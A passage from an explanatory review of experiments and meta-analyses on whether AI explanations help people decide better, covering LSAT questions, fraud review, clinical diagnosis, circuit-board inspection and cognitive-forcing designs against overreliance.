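| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
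|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The students with ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the AI's 60% and corrected more of its mistakes than any other group. Persuasion alone cannot explain this, because it would have made them accept more wrong answers. One possible reason is that ChatGPT-5's explanations for wrong answers contained flaws that a careful reader could find, whereas Bansal and colleagues wrote their arguments for wrong answers to match the tone and brevity of the explanations for correct ones. Probabilities were also a less useful alternative to explanations than in the earlier experiment, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

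The same paper reports no such benefit for visual puzzles. In that experiment, 100 students in five groups each solved ten puzzles. Those working alone scored 24.6%, while the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of the four. The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal arguments better than patterns of shapes.

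The LSAT result needs repeating because the experiment had only 20 students per group and ten hand-picked questions. It also had no group working without the AI, so it does not formally show that students and the AI did better together than either would alone. Still, students who scored 48.5% with the AI's answers would probably not have reached 72.5% without them.

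## Studies with professionals doing their own work

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students. Professionals may use explanations better, because they can judge whether a stated reason makes sense. If a model flags a payment because the billing and shipping addresses differ, a fraud analyst knows how often honest customers send gifts. Two research teams tested explanations with the same three fraud analysts, using payments to the same online retailer, and came to different conclusions.

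### Fraud review with half the payments fraudulent

The retailer's model scores each payment for its risk of fraud, and analysts review the payments that the model is unsure about. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, selected 1,300 of these payments so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 from the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

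The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when they also had explanations. Jesus and colleagues highlight in their abstract that every explanation method improved accuracy over the score alone, but they report in the results that none of these gains was statistically significant. Accuracy across the three methods combined was 58.3%, against 51.0% with the score alone, a borderline difference by a rough calculation (p ≈ .06).

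How these figures compare depends on the study's artificial fraud rate. With the data alone, the analysts caught 36% of frauds and wrongly blocked 16% of legitimate payments. With explanations, they caught fewer frauds (26% to 31%) but also blocked fewer legitimate payments (10% to 13%). If those rates held when only 15% of payments were fraudulent, accuracy would be 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The analysts would then be slightly more accurate with explanations than with the data alone, whereas in the study they were less accurate.

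The analysts also rated the three explanation methods. They gave LIME the lowest marks for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it, taking 50 seconds per payment compared with 46 for SHAP and 43 for TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter received the most positive answers, but the analysts were least accurate with it. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

### A closer copy of the job

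In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022; published 2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can in the live system. They also scored decisions by the money at stake and used 500 payments in each condition.

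Two of the seven conditions used placebo explanations, which look like real ones but give no useful reasons. One kind listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If placebos work as well as real explanations, any benefit must come from having something extra on the screen rather than from information about the model.

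| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Dollar regret | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
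| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any outcome. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. LIME slowed them by six seconds, but that difference could be due to chance.

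These times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated payment, to account for the senior colleague's work. Without the penalty, the analysts spent about 44 seconds with the data alone and 38 with the score. So about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, and only about six from faster reviewing. Also without the penalty, the analysts spent 42 to 49 seconds with real explanations and 49 to 53 with placebos.

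### Counting mistakes in dollars

The money-based score, percent dollar regret, is the share of the available revenue that wrong decisions lose:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

Amarasinghe and colleagues set the costs after analysing the data and consulting the analysts. A legitimate $100 sale is worth $400 to the retailer, including $300 of expected future business. Blocking it costs $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale ($50) and a 10% chance of losing the future business ($30). Approving a $100 fraud costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a fraud neither earns nor loses anything.

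Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analyst catches 7 frauds and blocks 16 legitimate sales, accuracy is 76% and the regret is

(8 × $300 + 16 × $80) / $34,000 = 10.8%

If the analyst instead catches 5 frauds and blocks 8 legitimate sales, accuracy rises to 82%, but the regret is

(10 × $300 + 8 × $80) / $34,000 = 10.7%

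Accuracy improves by six points because the analyst makes eight fewer mistakes on legitimate sales and only two more on frauds. But the retailer gains almost nothing, because one missed fraud costs as much as 3.75 blocked sales of the same value.

In the experiment, the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered regret by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Accuracy improved because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate sales, while they caught about the same share of frauds as before. If all payments had been the same size, this improvement would have lowered regret by about 1.4 points, so errors on large payments probably offset some of the gain. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the explanation with the largest losses.

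Regret is a noisy measure, though, because each condition had only about 75 frauds and their values varied widely. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The analysts caught fewer frauds with each kind of explanation, real or placebo, than with the score alone, but the difference for the three real kinds combined could be due to chance (p ≈ .13 by a rough calculation).

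### Confidence without better decisions

The analysts said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% with the score. Real explanations raised this by more than another ten points. The analysts said they had high-quality information for 43% of payments with the data alone and 54% with the score, and Amarasinghe and colleagues report a further rise of about ten points with real explanations.

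Placebo explanations did not have this effect. With them, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had only the data, even though they could still see all the data. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, and rated them accordingly. But they made about equally good decisions with either, so their ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them do their job.

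In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the interface to use the explanations to show them the relevant information so they wouldn't have to search for it.

### How far the two fraud studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their result "a drastically different conclusion" from that of Jesus and colleagues, and describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant, so the two results on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Neither study found clear evidence that explanations made the analysts more accurate than the score did.

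The studies' results differ more sharply on the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost six in 2022. The fraud rate alone cannot explain the difference. In 2021 the analysts caught fewer frauds and blocked more legitimate payments when they saw the score, so their accuracy would have fallen at any fraud rate. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the 2021 fall was significant only by a lenient standard (p = .08). The fraud rate, the available choices and the number of payments all changed between the studies, so nobody can say which change mattered.

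The order of the conditions is another problem. The analysts began with the data alone, then saw the score, then the real explanations, and finally the placebos. The share of payments they approved rose from 72% with the data alone to about 86% with the placebos. They may have become more lenient or less attentive as the study went on, which would lower the number of frauds they caught regardless of what they were shown. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may also have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end.

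Only three analysts who did this job were available for the study. They reviewed past payments, so their decisions had no consequences, and they received no feedback, which they said was an important difference from their normal work. Even a study this limited was hard to arrange. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the 2022 study, recall that the analysts had to take time from their regular duties, and the team began its next project, on document matching, with a simplified task.

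### Medical studies that cannot isolate the explanation

Similar constraints affect medical research. Lundberg and colleagues (2018) had five anaesthetists use recorded data from past operations to predict when a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. As the earlier comparison of teams with their AI showed, the anaesthetists predicted better with an AI that displayed its risk estimate and the reasons for it. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that nobody saw the risk estimate without the reasons, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the estimate.

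Trials can be run during live operations. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of a system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Patients' blood pressure was too low for a median of 8.0 minutes with the system and 32.7 minutes with standard care. The trial measured an outcome for patients, which none of the explanation studies did, but it compared the warning system with no system, so it cannot show what an explanation would add. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) still lists the lack of prospective trials, which follow patients from the point of treatment onwards, as one of the critical gaps in research on explanations in anesthesiology.

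Some studies include the right comparison but test only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but every recommendation was correct, so explanations that merely persuaded participants to follow the advice would also have raised accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects.

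### Biased advice in a hospital survey

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately included bad AI advice in their study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were based on the patients' medical images.

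Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard AI and explanations than without AI. This figure combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. Predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

The second result matters more to the case for explanations, because checking an AI's reasons should help most when the model is systematically biased. These clinicians were judging conditions they treat, and they had the patient's symptoms as well as the explanation, but they still did not reliably notice that the AI was misleading them. The survey format may have contributed, because a clinician on a ward can examine the patient again or order another test.

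### Doctors who changed their prescriptions

Some medical decisions have no agreed correct answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases. In some they saw only the patient's data, and in others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the factors that had influenced it most.

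The AI's suggestion shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without help. With an explanation added, the shift was 85. For the other drug, the two shifts were the same to two decimal places. On average, the explanations did not make the doctors follow the AI more closely. The study can show how much the advice influenced the doctors, but not whether they prescribed better.

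The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not predict how closely they followed the advice that came with them. But a doctor could find an explanation useful because it revealed a reason to reject the advice, which weakens this result as evidence against ratings. Some of these doctors commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible.

### Wide differences between clinicians

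An average effect can also be near zero because some clinicians gain and others lose. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one junior doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in each of three stages: alone, with an AI's estimate, and with the estimate plus an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the AI's training data, much as a clinician might recall a similar fetus they have seen before.

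Participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without. One participant's estimates agreed with the AI's 49% of the time before explanations and 98% after, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Age, clinical experience and prior attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit.

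In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, participants who said the explanations had helped did tend to reduce their errors more (a correlation of 0.74 between rated helpfulness and improvement). Nagendran and colleagues had compared ratings with how far participants followed the AI, but comparing them with improvement is the fairer test. Still, the study had only ten participants and examined many other characteristics, so the correlation doesn't settle the matter. Participants' ratings of trust in the AI did not rise with the explanations, though their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly.

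The task also differed somewhat from the participants' usual work. Sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements and, the researchers note, are not trained to estimate it by eye. The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of the group would have done better by copying it.

A larger group, doing a task closer to its expertise, had a similar average result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap also marked the areas that had influenced the AI. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. As in the ultrasound study, everyone went through the stages in the same order.

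Reviews that cover more kinds of medical decisions report mixed effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians accept more wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

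### Factory inspectors and radiologists who did better

The clearest benefit to professionals appears in two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. All saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. Each worker used only one version, so the order in which workers saw the versions could not affect the results.

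Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, while those who also saw the heatmap had 96.3%. The score-only group found 82% of defects and the heatmap group found 93%, and the heatmap did not slow workers down. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which 73% of the heatmap group exceeded. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot formally show complementary performance.

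The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Workers with the score alone wrongly overruled about 13 of its 195 correct judgements, while those with heatmaps overruled about three. Workers without the heatmap already corrected more than four of the five errors on average, so the heatmap could add little there. The improvement therefore came mostly from workers rejecting good advice less often, and the heatmap did not make them accept more bad advice.

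In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the AI's score and 83.8% with a heatmap added. They found 90.4% of lesions either way, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. This works out to about 14 false alarms on the 43 healthy X-rays with the score alone and 10 with the heatmap. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 57.7% for those without, so overreliance may have increased slightly, although this comparison again rests on only five AI errors.

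Senoner and colleagues argue that a heatmap adds no information to the AI's assessment, since the score stays the same. But it does show the worker where to look, which a low score for a whole circuit board does not, and ten seconds is not long to search. The heatmap may have helped by pointing to a possible defect that the worker could verify, rather than by helping them understand how the AI works. The fraud analysts could verify less from their explanations, which listed features of a payment but didn't settle whether an unusual feature meant fraud.

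The dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma study also had explanations that pointed to visible features. Their average gain over seeing the AI's diagnosis alone was 2.8 percentage points, or less than half a photograph out of the 16 each person judged. The gain varied widely, as it did among the sonographers. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the gain was clearer than in their 2024 study partly because they showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident, instead of all of them.

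People do not seem to have needed expertise to benefit from the heatmaps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The share of defects found rose by 11.3 points online and 11.0 at the factory.

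## Meta-analyses of people deciding with AI

Most of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect a small benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate, so it can detect smaller effects. The usual unit, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Its value depends on what people working with AI are compared with. A comparison with people alone measures augmentation, while a comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone measures complementary performance, or synergy.

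Suppose people score 60% alone, the AI scores 80%, the two together score 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points. Then

g against people alone = (75 − 60) / 10 = 1.5

g against the better of the two = (75 − 80) / 10 = −0.5

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### People with AI against either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 effect sizes in total. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

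The losses came from decision tasks, where g against the better of the two was −0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, g was 0.19. The creation figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. The AI did better in 249 of the 370 comparisons. In those, working with the AI raised people's performance by 0.73 but left them 0.53 below the AI alone. People did better in the other 121, and AI help raised their performance by 0.39. This gain counts as both augmentation and synergy because people were already the stronger partner.

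The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. Weighting −0.53 and 0.39 by the number of comparisons behind each gives the published average of −0.23. If people had been the stronger partner in half of the comparisons, the same calculation would give −0.07. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee commented that researchers tend to study tasks where AI performs well.

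Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across tasks. People judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. With bird photographs, they were correct 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

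### The 2026 update

The same researchers' October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents search for papers, select the ones that qualify and extract the numbers, and the researchers plan to rerun the process as new studies appear. The October update includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

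The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers had not measured the AI's performance alone. It also shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments that fit the overall pattern least well, though it is still significantly below zero. The difference between −0.35 and the −0.23 from 2024 could easily be due to chance.

In the 2024 analysis, average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues called a potential sign of progress. In the update's newer experiments, which used more capable AI, synergy did not continue to rise.

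The automated method seems fairly reliable. An auditing agent built on a different company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size. With a sample this small, errors could still affect up to about one paper in ten.

### Explanations and larger gains

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.62 in conditions with explanations and by 0.65 in conditions without. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people alone (p = .002). The researchers do not report a similar association for synergy.

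Neither result isolates the effect of an explanation. A person's gain from explained advice has two parts:

gain over working alone = (advice only − alone) + (explained advice − advice only)

When people do better with explained AI advice than alone, the gain can come from the advice, the explanation or both, and a comparison between different experiments mixes these effects. Suppose that in one experiment people score 60% alone, 75% with advice and 75% with advice and an explanation. In another, which tests no explanations, people score 70% alone and 75% with advice. The gain over working alone is 15 points with explanations and 5 without, although the explanations added nothing.

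Differences like this could easily have produced the 2026 result. The same analysis found larger gains when the AI was stronger than people and when the participants were not crowd workers. If studies with explanations more often had those conditions, explanations would appear to help even if they had no effect. The researchers analysed each feature separately, so they could not rule this out. They also did not correct for the number of features they tested, and they describe these analyses as exploratory.

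The 2024 result is equally weak evidence that explanations do nothing. Partly because of it, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on studying explanations. But a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true difference between a loss of 0.20 and a gain of 0.14, so explanations could still have a small benefit.

### Explanations with feedback

Explanations may help only people who can learn from them. Someone who finds out the right answer after each decision could notice what the AI's explanations look like when it is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* by re-analysing the 74 papers from 2024. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in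 a single session without this feedback.

When people had both explanations and feedback, their performance with AI compared with the better of the person or the AI alone gave a g of 0.30 (24 effect sizes). With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31 (148 effect sizes). The interval for the first estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it does not establish synergy. The difference between the two estimates was 0.60, with an interval that starts at zero. In conditions without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear link between feedback and synergy.

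None of the 74 papers described an experiment that gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the contrast is between different experiments. Only four papers combined explanations with feedback. By the supplement's counts, two of these, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) and Yang and colleagues (2020), contributed at most seven of the 24 effect sizes. At least 17 must then come from the other two, the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020). The exact split is uncertain because the supplement's counts for the ten papers with feedback add up to 68 effect sizes, while the article gives 98.

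Neither of these papers found that explanations helped. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, with or without explanations, so explanations cannot account for the positive synergy. Alufaisan and Marusich found that AI predictions tended to improve accuracy, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything. Explanations and feedback together are supposed to improve people's ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Alufaisan and Marusich's participants could do this to some extent, but explanations did not significantly change how well they did it.

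Berger and colleagues checked other possible causes, including whether the person or the AI was stronger, by adding them to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. But when two papers supply most of the data, no statistical adjustment can reliably separate the effect of feedback from the effects of whatever else was unusual about them.

Berger and colleagues found some more direct evidence that people learn. In three datasets that recorded every decision, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This doesn't show that explanations add more when people also get feedback. To test that properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

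### Explained advice against advice alone

Two meta-analyses pooled experiments that isolate the effect of explanations by using a baseline in which people got the AI's advice without them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included 11 such comparisons, with 999 participants. The average effect of explanations was 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

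Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation, so they had to leave out the study by Bansal and colleagues, whose baseline included confidence scores. Two of the 11 comparisons tested only confidence scores, and one of them carried more weight than any other comparison. Removing both barely changes the average, which is then about 0.09 using the published weights.

The individual results varied widely. Alufaisan and Marusich tested the same kind of rule-based explanation on two tasks. People were less accurate with it when predicting whether defendants would reoffend (60.0% against 63.9%) and more accurate when predicting incomes (73% against 70%). The largest benefit, 1.36, came from the examples in van der Waa and colleagues' small insulin experiment.

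Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the comparison with far more data, from 7,706 participants. The average effect was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points. At that spread, an effect of 0.09 raises accuracy by between half a point and one point.

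An effect this small explains why so many single experiments found nothing. A researcher would need more than 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Bansal and colleagues had only about 100.

Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding many participants after the fact. Explanations appeared to help most in high-risk studies (0.28) and least in low-risk ones (0.05, interval −0.04 to 0.14). Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

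The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. The average was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe how the case would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. These averages combine many tasks, so one kind could still be clearly better for some tasks and worse for others.

| Meta-analysis | Against people alone | Against the better of the two | Against advice alone |
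|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | −0.23 | Not tested |
| *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 | 0.53 | −0.35 | Not tested |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 | Not tested | 0.07 |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | Not tested | 0.09 |

In the last two rows, everyone with AI help also had explanations, while the first two rows include people with and without them. The gains over people alone are similar in all four rows, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. Some experiments appear in more than one meta-analysis, so the rows are not fully independent. The gains in the first column may be somewhat inflated. In both the 2024 analysis and its update, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

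### Variation and the choice of studies

An average is a poor guide to a particular system if the results vary widely. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments and conditions rather than sampling error. The reported variance implies that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.4 and 1.9. Although the average was negative, people working with AI were more accurate than either people or AI alone in 44% of the comparisons that measured accuracy on decisions.

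The effect of explanations over advice alone seems to vary less. In Haag's data, about half of the variation was real rather than due to chance, and removing five extreme comparisons reduced that share to 15%. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, but the average hardly changed, which suggests that a small effect is typical. Exceptions are more plausible in the earlier analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, where the likely effect in a new setting is between −0.59 and 0.74.

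Haag's selection rules also shaped the result. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice could affect the later stage. This is a sensible precaution, but it rules out the studies of fraud analysts, dermatologists and sonographers described earlier. The analysis also covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, so it excludes estimates of apartment prices or fetal age. Haag set aside another 15 reports because participants had to predict the AI's output, so the analysis cannot show whether explanations that help people predict an AI also help them decide.

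Berger and colleagues classed all 370 effect sizes from 2024 as coming from laboratory or online settings rather than real workplaces. They cite the criticism that many such experiments do not give participants enough information to find the right answer.

Crowd workers supplied 164 of those effect sizes. Their average synergy was −0.29, compared with −0.14 for other participants, a difference that could be due to chance. But the 2026 update found that crowd workers gained significantly less from AI than other people. Experiments on crowd workers may therefore understate how much AI advice would help others. They may not understate the value of explanations, since the heatmaps in the circuit-board experiments helped online workers almost as much as factory workers.

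Most of these experiments also give every mistake the same weight. The referee who raised the choice of tasks argued that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions mainly to catch rare, serious errors, which an average score hides. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and recommended measures that include the cost of each kind of error, as the dollar score in the second fraud study did.

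## Why explanations go unused or add little

An explanation can fail to improve a decision because people don't read it, or because they read it and learn nothing that would change their answer. Either could account for the average effect of only 0.09 that Haag found when explanations accompanied AI advice. If people skip explanations, a designer can make them easier to use or harder to ignore, but reading them more carefully only wastes time if they tell people nothing new.

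### Making people think before they accept advice

The nutrition experiments, including the think-aloud sessions, led Buçinca and colleagues to suspect that people skip explanations when they can decide without them. If so, making people think should reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers, who replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates on each plate. They took cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt snap judgements. Their simulated AI was right 75% of the time and otherwise overlooked the main source of carbohydrate.

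Every version of the AI gave an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible substitutes. Two versions showed everything at once. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove, and ratings out of 5.

| Measure | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
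|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than people using the forcing designs.

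It is also unclear whether the explanations contributed to the improvement. People using the forcing designs were better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted about 67% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% and 64% for the others. But they could have done this by forming their own opinion first and sticking to it. To find out, the researchers would have needed a forcing design that gave advice without an explanation.

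Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. The researchers also found that people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. That correlation could arise even if the designs made no difference, because a trusting person accepts more bad advice with any interface.

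The trade-off was clearer among people with a high "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. With forcing, their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 77% to 57%, and trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and trust stayed at 3.93.

Later studies of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants answered first and then saw an explanation for choosing the AI's answer over theirs. They accepted wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation.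 The researchers suspect that the explanation was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. Getting people to read an explanation can therefore backfire if it makes a wrong answer persuasive.

### The cost of checking the AI

Accepting advice without checking it can also be a reasonable choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this idea, a right answer is worth b, the AI is wrong with probability e, and checking costs c but lets the person correct every mistake. Checking is then worthwhile if

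e·b > c

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each right answer earns a person 50 cents, checking the AI's answer is worth up to 10 cents a question. If the bonus is one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the answer easier to check, but only if checking the explanation takes much less effort than solving the problem.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer and half also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

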